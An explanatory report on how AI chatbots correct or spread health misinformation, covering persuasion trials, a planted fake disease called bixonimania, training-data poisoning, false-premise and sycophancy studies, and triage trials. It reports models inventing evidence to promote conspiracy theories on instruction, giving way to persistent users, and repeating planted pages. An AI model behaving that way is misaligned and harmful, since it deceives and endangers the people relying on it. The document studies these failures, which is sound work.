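The 20% figure is an average, not the share of believers who gave up their theory. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, 23% of people who started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it after a full conversation, compared with 1.5% after an unrelated chat. Most of the others still thought the theory more likely true than false, though often with less confidence.

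The effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted two months, while more than half of the gain in intentions to vaccinate against HPV had disappeared within 15 days. Different models and participants may explain some of this gap, but one outcome was also a belief and the other an intention. Someone who learns why a piece of evidence for a conspiracy is wrong may never have reason to think about it again, whereas a parent who intends to vaccinate has to keep that intention through busy weeks and perhaps a discouraging talk with a relative. A chatbot run by a clinic could let parents book during the conversation, which would make the intention useful even if it later faded.

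### The same method can spread false beliefs

If people change their minds because a program supplies relevant evidence, they may also do so when it makes the evidence up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a model instructed to argue for or against it.

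| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Except when the model was restricted to accurate claims, arguing against the theory was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for it. GPT-4o agreed to promote the theory about as often with its normal safeguards as without them. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. In the first experiment, participants rated the misleading model as more collaborative than the model that told them the theory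 was false, and rated its arguments as stronger, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that an assistant has given good information.

Unlike the other recent models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but in early 2026 most had not.

The instruction to use only accurate claims removed about two thirds of the harm and left the corrections nearly as effective as before. Some harm remained because a model can mislead with true statements, which is easy to do with vaccines. For example, a program could accurately list people who died in the month after a vaccination but leave out that, among millions of people, many die in any month. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not catch this omission.

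A second conversation correcting the false claims reversed the damage and brought belief below its starting level. The participant who had been 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%. But the researchers provided this correction immediately, and someone whom an assistant misleads at home has no reason to expect one.

After a conversation against a theory, the share of people who said they would post in support of it fell by about 24 percentage points. Conversations in favour of a theory raised that share by less than 9 points, even with the most effective models. As in Kenya and Nigeria, these were intentions about mock posts, but they suggest that someone can come to partly believe a rumour without being willing to repeat it in public.

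### Who agrees to talk to a chatbot

All of these results come from people who agreed to take part. In China, teachers invited the parents, and only 346 of the 3,894 on the class lists did not respond. That is an excellent response rate, but parents may find it hard to refuse their child's teacher. The American and British trials recruited people who answer surveys for money. Sehgal and colleagues paid participants the equivalent of $18 an hour, and 72% of them were women.

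More people also abandoned the chatbots than the other conditions. In the Sehgal trial, 72 parents in the two chatbot groups opened the survey containing the conversation but never gave a final answer, compared with 20 in the other two groups. Those who left were slightly more hesitant about vaccines. The researchers used statistical methods to fill in the missing answers, but they could not tell from these whether a parent left because the chatbot was irritating. If the conversation had no effect on any of the missing parents, the usual-style chatbot's immediate gain of 12 points would fall to about 10.

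Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments in *Just the Facts* and found that the effect of the conversation grew by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI. People with fairly low trust still moved by nearly 11 points. In the experiments on promoting conspiracies, people who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. These results cover only people who completed the conversation, and someone who distrusts both vaccines and AI would probably not have taken part.

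### A program built to correct and an assistant someone happens to ask

Researchers in these trials had decided beforehand which belief was false or which vaccine the chatbot should encourage, and in China they had also checked the database. Participants usually stated a belief and a reason for it before the chatbot replied. But a parent using an ordinary assistant may ask only how much the vaccine costs, which gives the assistant no sign that the parent is really worried about infertility.

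A model told only to inform people reduced conspiracy beliefs as much as one told to persuade them, so an assistant may be able to correct a false belief without being told to persuade. But it still needs to get the facts right and identify which belief needs correcting.

The trial chatbots' accuracy offers limited reassurance. A clinician found no errors in 50 of the Sehgal chatbots' replies, but with a sample that small the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, and the researchers had picked these replies from those richest in evidence. General models have done worse on a wider range of health questions. Marcos Fernández-Pichel, whose team compared them with search engines, told Vaccines Today in 2025 that 10% to 15% of the models' answers were inaccurate. Adding web search results brought smaller free models up to the level of the best ones. Today's models are stronger than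 those his team tested.

An ordinary user can also keep arguing for as long as they like, whereas the trials usually ended after a few exchanges. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a study that repeated the same false statement to seven models. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed it. Some models accepted the statement, rejected it and accepted it again. If each reply were independent, a user who repeated a claim five times would get at least one affirmation from the worst model with a probability of:

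1 − (1 − 0.123)⁵ ≈ 48%

For the best model, the figure is about 0.4%. Replies within a conversation are not really independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a determined believer could often get a weak model to agree and would then have a quotation to show other people.

Researchers could test how a general assistant affects vaccination by repeating the Chinese trial with more groups. Some classes would get a link to the checked chatbot, some to a general assistant and some to an official page, all with the same reminders. The researchers would check vaccination records after a year, by which time most parents on the waiting list should have had their appointment.

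## An invented disease and how chatbots repeated it

The chatbot for Chinese parents took its information from a database that experts had checked. Ordinary AI assistants learn from the open web, where anyone can publish, and often search it as well. In 2024 a Swedish team at the University of Gothenburg, led by the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström, tested whether chatbots would repeat claims about a disease that did not exist, and several did within weeks.

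### What the team invented

The team called the disease bixonimania and said that blue light from screens supposedly turned the eyelids pink. In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström told Rachel Feltman that she got the idea from teaching medicine and psychology students, few of whom knew where a language model gets its information. Much of that information comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying web pages since 2007. She wanted a clear example that students could follow from a first mention online to a chatbot's answer.

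In early 2024 the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium. It then put two papers on Preprints.org, a server for studies that have not been peer reviewed. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), went online on 26 April. It claimed that the disease affected about 1 person in 90,000 and that a program could detect it with 92% accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and described a trial in which people spent up to 12 hours a day near a blue lamp for four weeks.

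Both papers looked like ordinary research at a glance, but the team had filled them with clues:

- The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The author's university does not exist, and neither does its city.
- The title of the second paper says that the trial had an "r-BS design".
- Its methods section says that the team recruited "fifty made-up individuals".
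- The money came from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, "for its work in advanced trickery".
- The "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red.
- The participants included people with skin types Q and Z, on a scale that really runs from I to VI.

At least one of the papers also stated that all of it was made up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which summarises an investigation by the journal Nature. The second paper doesn't contain that sentence, so it was presumably in the first.

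The team knew its claims were false, so the papers were, strictly speaking, disinformation, although they were meant to teach. Osmanovic Thunström says the team consulted doctors and patients about how to avoid harm. The invented condition was mild, and someone who believed in it would probably have done nothing more harmful than buy tinted glasses.

### Who repeated it

Nature found that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. The AI search engine Perplexity also treated it as real, according to Tangermann in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, but more worryingly, others came from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light that did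 not mention bixonimania.

Osmanovic Thunström also described the symptoms to the chatbot without naming the disease. It first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, which was sensible. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the common explanations and said she spent a lot of time in front of a screen. A user with an ordinary eye complaint would probably have stopped asking before then.

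Doctors repeated the claim too. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes at a hospital in northern India. Patients with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild darkening. Bixonimania fitted this finding, and they described it as "an emerging form" of the condition, citing one of the fake papers. They may have found the reference through a chatbot, or searched for it themselves and not read past the abstract. The peer reviewers did not catch the error either.

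Cureus, the journal that published the study, retracted it on 30 March 2026 after Nature asked about it. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), lists three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and records that the three doctors disagreed with the decision. For 16 months, a chatbot looking for better evidence than a preprint could have found this peer-reviewed article. Osmanovic Thunström believes the article made the models more inclined to treat the disease as real, though she gives no measurements.

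The chatbots' answers did not improve steadily. In March 2026 ChatGPT told Nature that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it answered that the disease was real. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. That may be true in general, but one correct answer does not show that an error has gone. After Nature published its article in April, several assistants began to give the right answer, but by then a search would also have found news reports about the hoax.

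### A planted source

A false page can affect an assistant's answers through training or through a web search. Osmanovic Thunström's account focuses on training, but the dates suggest that training didn't produce the first answers. Chatbots were already describing the disease in April 2024, when the first paper had been online for less than a week and the blog posts for about a month. Companies generally need months to collect text, train a model and release it. The chatbots probably found the posts or the paper by searching, or some of them built on what the user had written.

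False text in training data can still be a problem. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues altered a model's training data so that false medical text made up 0.001% of it. Harmful answers to questions designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard tests did not change, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

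Even so small a share is a great deal of text. In a training set of one trillion words, it would be:

10¹² words × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁷ words

That is 10 million words, whereas the Gothenburg team's posts and papers probably came to a few thousand. A model might need fewer examples to learn a word that appears nowhere else, but changing its answers about a well-known disease through training would require publishing on a large scale. When a chatbot searches the web, a single page can be enough. Search Engine Journal reports that a BBC journalist published a joke article on a personal website, naming himself the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Gemini, ChatGPT and the AI summaries above Google's search results were repeating the claim, but Claude did not.

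Google replied that results can be poorer for "data voids", subjects on which hardly anyone has published anything. The objection is fair, since few people want to know which journalists are good at eating hot dogs. Bixonimania was also a data void, because nobody had heard of it and so no medical authority had published a page saying that it did not exist. Familiar myths are easier to handle. A search for vaccines and autism, for example, turns up many pages that explain the evidence.

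But an epidemic also creates data voids, and people urgently want them filled. In the first days of an outbreak, there may be a new name for a disease, a drug few people have heard of or a rumour about one hospital. A false page written that morning may be the only page on the subject. A sincere post by a frightened parent can have the same effect as a deliberately planted one.

### A false premise in the question

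Sometimes the false claim is in the user's question. A user might ask what dose of a certain herb cures Ebola, which takes for granted that the herb works. If the assistant supplies a dose, it confirms the rumour without stating it.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, measured how often this happens with medical details. The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 300 short patient descriptions and had doctors check them. Each contained one invented item: a laboratory test, a physical sign or scan finding, or a disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called the "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers gave the cases to six models and counted an error whenever a model elaborated on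 the invented item instead of questioning it.

They tried three versions of the test, which produced 5,400 answers in all. One version used the models' standard settings, another removed most of the randomness from their output, and the third added a brief warning that some of the information might be inaccurate.

| | Standard settings | With the warning | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% | 33% |
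| GPT-4o, the best model | 53% | 23% | 57% |

Removing randomness from the models' choice of words made no significant difference, which suggests that interpreting an invented test was their most probable response and not an occasional unlucky one.

In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, one of the researchers says the warning cut errors nearly in half. That is roughly right for GPT-4o, but errors across the six models together fell by only a third. Even with the warning, GPT-4o accepted the invented item in almost one case in four. Still, a company could add the warning to every health conversation with almost no effort and without asking users to do anything.

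A warning may also make a model wrongly reject genuine cases. The experiment could not measure how often this happens, because every case contained an invented item. In May 2026, few people outside virology had heard of Bundibugyo virus, and an assistant that dismissed it as an invention would have misled people in Ituri. The true rumours in Haiti and Beni also showed that disbelieving people can do harm. A better test would mix invented items with real but obscure ones and count both kinds of mistake.

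The test is also rather artificial. People who show a doctor a laboratory result normally have a real one, so it is reasonable for a model to accept most of what it reads. The researchers did not ask doctors the same questions, and some busy doctors might also have guessed what "serum neurostatin" meant. But a doctor can ask to see the laboratory report, and an assistant could have asked what the test was.

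Newer models do not necessarily do better. According to the technology company Respan, a follow-up in 2026 found that GPT-5 accepted the invented item in 65% of cases under standard settings, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A model that is better at medicine may also be better at inventing a plausible meaning for an unfamiliar term, but the result does not establish that this caused the difference.

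### Agreeing with the user

An assistant may reject a false claim at first and then accept it when the user insists, partly because training on people's preferences can reward agreement. The Rochester Institute of Technology's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes the institute's test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and DeepSeek. When asked whether a film contains an invented scene, a chatbot will probably answer correctly that it does not. If the user presses, many models then agree that it does and describe the scene. The five differed in how easily they gave way. The study was not about health, but the experiment in which users kept repeating false statements found the same weakness.

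Users can also lend a claim authority. In 2026 Omar and a larger group of colleagues published a study in The Lancet Digital Health that placed false medical claims in three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes, health myths from Reddit, and short invented cases. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* counts nine leading models and more than a million prompts, while the University of Nebraska Medical Center gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The counts may differ because they include different models.

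The researchers also argued for the claims using common fallacies. Most of these made the models less likely to accept a false claim, perhaps because a bad argument suggests that something is wrong. But *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that appeals to authority and "slippery slope" arguments, in which one small step supposedly leads to disaster, made the models more likely to accept one. Larger models tended to resist false claims better, with exceptions.

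The result for authority matters because rumours often come with a source. People rarely tell an assistant that a claim is going round, and are more likely to write that a nurse at the hospital told their cousin. The nurse may exist and may even be right, so the assistant should neither accept the claim on the nurse's authority nor accuse the cousin of lying. It can ask what the nurse actually said, or explain what would have to be true for the claim to hold.

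### False balance

An answer can also amplify a false claim by presenting it as one side of a debate. Suppose an assistant had told a user in 2024 that some researchers link bixonimania to blue light, while others question whether it is a separate condition. The answer would have sounded careful even though the researchers who made the link did not exist and nobody had yet written anything questioning whether the condition was separate.

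Assistants can create false balance because search results don't show how much evidence supports each page. If three pages support a claim and three deny it, the simplest summary gives each side a sentence. Such a summary of the rumour about cholera powder in Haiti would have been dangerous. To avoid this, an assistant has to state how strong the evidence is on each side, and say plainly when one side has none.

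Tests that mark each answer as accepting or rejecting a claim are poor at measuring this. An answer that gives equal space to both sides does neither, so the result depends on how the researchers score it. They could instead ask readers afterwards how likely the claim is to be true, as Carey and colleagues did with the Zika corrections.

### Confident detail

A chatbot can also make a false claim more convincing by adding detail. Mahmud Omar, who led the Mount Sinai study, said that the models often expanded on the false information and gave "confident explanations for non-existent conditions". A person who asks about one unfamiliar term may get back a cause, typical symptoms and a recommended treatment. Each addition makes the disease sound more familiar and gives the user more false information to pass on to relatives.

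The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found an example outside medicine when it asked ChatGPT about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station that people were sharing as a missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT replied that the video showed a fire in a residential building on a particular street in Tel Aviv, and named the Israeli outlet that had supposedly first posted it and the date. All of this was wrong, but the invented address and date made the answer look carefully checked.

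Extra detail can even spoil a correct answer. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, a Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, citing fake news articles as evidence. In an outbreak, an assistant might correctly deny that a hospital was injecting people with a virus and then give the wrong number to call for help.

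The harm from an invented detail depends on what the detail is. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tested five models on 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. They point out that most studies count an invented reference and an invented treatment protocol as equal errors, although a clinician would act on them very differently. The same applies to rumours. An assistant that invents a dose for a herbal remedy may poison someone, so that error is more serious than inventing the remedy's history.

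### How often assistants repeat false claims

Estimates of how often assistants repeat falsehoods vary widely because researchers ask them very different questions. An audit in the medical journal BMJ Open found one of the worst results for health. Assistants did better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Full Fact's trial, which began in February 2026, found more mistakes.

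| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BMJ Open audit | Health questions designed to strain chatbots | 49.6% of 250 answers problematic |
| NPR | False narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia | Chatbots mostly debunked them |
| Full Fact | Claims circulating online, mostly about images and news | 39 major errors in five months |

The BMJ Open figure is not the chance that an ordinary health answer is wrong. The auditors used free versions of chatbots from February 2025, and they chose questions that would expose weaknesses. That is a good way to find faults, but it tells us little about how common they are in everyday use. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of real health questions are as difficult as the audit's, and that chatbots give problematic answers to 2% of the rest. The overall share would be:

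5% × 49.6% + 95% × 2% ≈ 4.4%

During an epidemic, though, the difficult questions may become much more common. If half of all questions were like the audit's, the share would rise to about 26% even if the chatbots stayed the same.

In a much more recent test for NPR, Huo (2026) found that chatbots were better than search engines at not spreading the falsehoods uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, although they also challenged the falsehoods most of the time. This is a problem for health information because people see the summaries without choosing to consult an AI, and may read nothing else. The chatbots' good result may not carry over to local rumours. Journalists and researchers have studied state propaganda closely and published many rebuttals that a search can find, but there may be none for a rumour from a mining town in Ituri.

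Full Fact deliberately tested chatbots in that situation. Just before publishing an article on a claim, its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about it. At that point there was often little reliable information online. None of the listed errors concerned a disease or a treatment, and most involved pictures or video, which are hard to identify. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate.

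The companies objected to the method. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used a connection meant for software developers, which does not reproduce what ordinary ChatGPT users see, and had supplied links to posts rather than the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its own website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it tried them. The first objections are reasonable. Google's retest is less persuasive because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company, when Gemini could already find Full Fact's articles, so it could not show what Gemini would have told users on the day a claim first spread.

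Chatbots can also produce false health claims when users ask for them. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found substantial weaknesses in the safeguards of every model it tested.

The health tests are therefore either old or narrow, and the newest broad tests are not about health. The models in use at the end of 2026 are considerably stronger than those in the BMJ Open audit and probably reject well-known health myths more reliably. They may not do as well with a claim that appeared yesterday, such as a rumour that a particular clinic has run out of a drug, because medical knowledge is not enough to check it.

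### The same error for many people

Rumours change as they pass from person to person. In northern Liberia, an incident involving a feverish child and an ambulance became a story about vaccinated children being taken to hospital. An AI assistant, by contrast, can give its users much the same claim each time. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* emphasises how fast misinformation now spreads, but this uniformity may matter just as much.

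Suppose 1,000 people ask about a rumour, and any source they consult has a 10% chance of being wrong. If each person asks a different neighbour, and the neighbours make their mistakes independently, about 100 people will get a wrong answer, and the number will nearly always be between 80 and 120. If everyone asks the same assistant and gets the same answer, the average is still 100, but there is a 90% chance that nobody is misled and a 10% chance that all 1,000 are.

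Errors that everyone shares are also harder to notice. Most people who asked their neighbours would have the right answer and could object when someone repeated the wrong one. People who had all asked the assistant would agree with each other, and might take this as confirmation. Neither case is quite realistic, since neighbours pick up rumours from each other and an assistant's answers vary. But the more people rely on a few models, the closer a town comes to the second case.

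Checking an answer with a second assistant may not help much. Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT and Perplexity all described bixonimania as real, but they had probably all relied on the same few pages. Their agreement was no more independent than the UN agencies' shared reluctance to blame the peacekeepers in Haiti. A user therefore needs to know where an answer came from as well as how many assistants give it.

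One repair to a shared error can reach everyone who asks afterwards. Nobody could have retracted every version of the ambulance story, but a company can change a model, block an unreliable page or add an instruction to every conversation. Outsiders can sometimes help correct answers too. After Full Fact published its article on a fake photograph of an aircraft window, all the models that had wrongly identified the picture as real gave the correct answer.

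Such repairs may be slow or incomplete. Preprints.org withdrew the second bixonimania paper on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it and only days after Nature's article. Of the 39 errors Full Fact found, six occurred after the relevant article had appeared, and in five of those at least one model still repeated its original mistake. Companies also run different models, so correcting one doesn't help people who use another.

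A faulty correction would also reach everyone. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, after Full Fact published its article, but the corrected answer included the false claim that he was not the mayor.

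## The Oxford trial of people using chatbots to decide what to do

A chatbot can misinform people by describing an invented disease, but people can also go wrong when its information is right. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 1,298 adults in Britain. Volunteers who consulted a chatbot about a patient's symptoms named the illness less often than those who had no chatbot.

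### Two questions about ten patients

Doctors wrote ten scenarios for the trial. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and another about a new mother who feels constantly exhausted and out of breath. Each volunteer had to say what condition might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine.

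The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* reports the results.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Volunteers with a chatbot | At most 34.5% | About 43% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

In an emergency, choosing the right level of care matters more than naming the illness, because someone who gets to hospital in time doesn't need to know what the illness is called. The models on their own chose the right level of care about 56% of the time, so a volunteer who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would have been right only 13 percentage points more often than the control group.

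Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that the models' results "alone" are somewhat misleading, because people with expertise had probably written the queries. A doctor who writes a scenario has already decided which details matter, so part of the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% reflects the doctor's work. But this does not explain why the control group, which worked from the same scenarios, did better with a search engine than the chatbot users did.

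The volunteers were not ill themselves, so it is hard to say whether sick people would have done better or worse. A real patient can remember how a pain began instead of having to rely on a scenario, but may also be frightened or in too much pain to type.

### Where the information was lost

People can leave out important information when they describe symptoms to a chatbot. Of the two volunteers who described symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, only the one who mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly got the right advice. Doctors suspect a bleed when a headache reaches full strength almost at once, so the speed was probably the most important detail in the scenario, but a person without medical training has no particular reason to mention it.

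GPT-4o could have asked the other volunteer how quickly the pain began. That volunteer had also reported a stiff neck, itself a warning sign. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior researcher, told Science News that people tend to give information a little at a time, and that partial or irrelevant details easily distract chatbots. The researchers also read 30 conversations closely and found, according to Nature Asia (2026), that volunteers often gave incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information in return.

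Even more was lost after the chatbot had answered. The models named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but no more than 34.5% of volunteers named one in their final answer. Even if all of those volunteers had taken the condition from the chatbot, the share who did so after it came up would have been at most:

34.5% ÷ 73% ≈ 47%, or 34.5% ÷ 65% ≈ 53%

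So roughly half of the volunteers who received a correct suggestion did not use it. A GP on the research team explains in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that people did not always notice the right condition or remember it afterwards. The replies also often mixed good suggestions with poor ones. Suppose a chatbot had listed dehydration, migraine and a bleed as possible causes of the young man's headache. The volunteer lacked the medical knowledge to choose between them, and dehydration sounds quite likely after a night out. A safer reply would have begun by telling him to get emergency help and listed the possible causes later.

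### Why exam questions did not predict the failures

The researchers compared the volunteers' results with the models' scores on MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the model scored higher on the exam questions than the volunteers using it scored in the trial. In some cases, the model scored above 80% and the volunteers below 20%.

Simulated conversations, in which a second model plays the patient, did not predict the failures either. A model playing a patient presumably reports more of the scenario than a person would, and it is unlikely to overlook a sentence in the reply. Developers can make simulated patients more varied. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, for example, used 60 invented Japanese people who differed in income, access to care and trust in medicine, and found that the model often underestimated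 the urgency of warning signs. The audit did not include real people reading the model's answers and deciding what to do.

The three models in the Oxford trial were among the best available in late 2024, so they are now about two years old. Today's models have more medical knowledge, but lack of knowledge was not the main problem in the trial. It matters more whether newer models ask for missing details and make the urgent part of an answer hard to miss.

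### Tests of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested its advice on how urgently patients needed care, using 60 patient descriptions. Each description had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. The program had to choose one of four levels, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department immediately. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52%, it chose too low a level of urgency.

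The figure covers fewer emergencies than it seems to. The 64 responses came from 16 versions of just four descriptions, which concerned two conditions: a serious asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers also collected 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health underestimated none of them. If we put all the emergencies together, the error rate is:

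33 ÷ (64 + 128) ≈ 17%

Neither 52% nor 17% is the rate for real emergencies, because that depends on how many of them look like textbook cases.

The asthma errors are still worrying. In one version, the patient had slightly too much carbon dioxide in the blood, which ChatGPT Health correctly described as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Irrelevant details could also change its response. When a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a suicide helpline appeared in all 16 responses, but it appeared in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results.

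OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect normal use, because people can ask follow-up questions and add context (Advisory Board, 2026). The test had instructed the program to choose an answer even if it would normally have asked for more information. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the format mattered. They gave the same 60 descriptions to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

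| How the researchers presented the four emergency descriptions | Responses rated not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original wording, with a choice of four levels | 17% |
| Wording like a patient's, with a free answer | 50% |
| Wording like a patient's, with a choice of four levels | 21% |

The 50% overstates how dangerous the free answers were. In every answer counted as an error, the model had told the patient to get care the same day, which was scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". For the diabetic patient, the models typically advised measuring blood sugar and ketones (acids that build up when the body lacks insulin), and going to the emergency department if they were high or the patient could not measure them. About 60% of all the free answers made part of the advice depend on something the patient had to check or watch for, and 37% asked a question. Some of the measured error comes from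 disagreement between doctors. One who reviewed a small sample thought same-day care was appropriate in these cases, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues thought no experienced clinician would delay.

Advice that contains an "if" is often medically sound, but it works only when the patient notices the condition and applies it correctly. The Oxford volunteers often failed to use a correct suggestion even when they had nothing to measure. Neither test of urgency shows what patients would have done next, because every conversation ended after one answer.

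More recent models still underestimate some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* examined 50 answers from each of three models to high-risk questions about breathing. The advice was not urgent enough in 4 answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1. Users cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to spot such errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated 23 emergencies and rated their confidence as high every time. The messages in that test had a median length of 564 words, probably much more than most people in a crisis would write.

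### Programs that ask questions first

In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers tested whether a program suggests more accurate diagnoses when it interviews the user. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a program built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, much as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers counted a list as accurate if one of its first five entries matched the diagnosis the user reported receiving from a health care provider.

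On average, the versions that asked for more information were about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead the conversation. Versions that used the standard questions doctors learn in training got 77.5% right, and those that chose their own questions got 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The program was more accurate than clinicians who read the same conversations, although those clinicians could not ask questions or examine anyone.

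Interviews can therefore recover some of the information people leave out. However, the study measured the program's accuracy, not its users' decisions. A reader given a list of five possible illnesses also has to pick out the right one, and the Oxford volunteers had trouble with much the same task.

People may be more patient with questions than developers expect. In interviews for Sayres, Hao and colleagues' *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants valued being asked for details even when this delayed the answer by several turns. In a blinded, randomised comparison, people rated the version that asked questions as more helpful and more relevant. However, people can like a conversation that leads them to a poor decision.

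No one seems to have repeated the Oxford trial with the general assistants of late 2026. The trial with Chinese parents provides stronger evidence that people can do better with a chatbot, but the parents were deciding about a single vaccine, a much narrower decision than the Oxford volunteers faced.

### Correct advice that people cannot follow

Even someone who understands an answer perfectly may be unable to act on it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the WHO's "Safe Hands" campaign encouraged people to wash their hands with soap under running water for 40 to 60 seconds. Zvobgo and Do (2020), in *COVID-19 and the call for ‘Safe Hands’*, examined what this meant for Chitungwiza, a city in Zimbabwe with an intermittent water supply. As an invented example, a tap that runs at 6 litres a minute would use 4 to 6 litres for each wash. If five people in a household each washed six times a day, they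 would need:

5 × 6 × 4 to 6 litres = 120 to 180 litres a day

That is six to nine 20-litre containers, which someone may have to carry home. People with a tap would need much less if they turned it off while they scrubbed.

The social scientists' briefing on the 2026 Ebola outbreak warns that people get frustrated by advice they lack the means to follow. It draws on a survey from Goma, a large city in eastern Congo. Hamuli, Mayhew and Sahani (2023), in *Humanitarian sector (international non-governmental organisations) support to the community in Goma city/DRC*, questioned 100 residents in 2022 about the response to COVID-19. About a third had expected international aid organisations to provide handwashing devices in public places, and 42% said these organisations had been completely absent from their community's response. They warn that such disappointment can create resentment. The survey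 is small, but it suggests that giving people advice without the means to follow it could also reduce their trust in whoever gives it.

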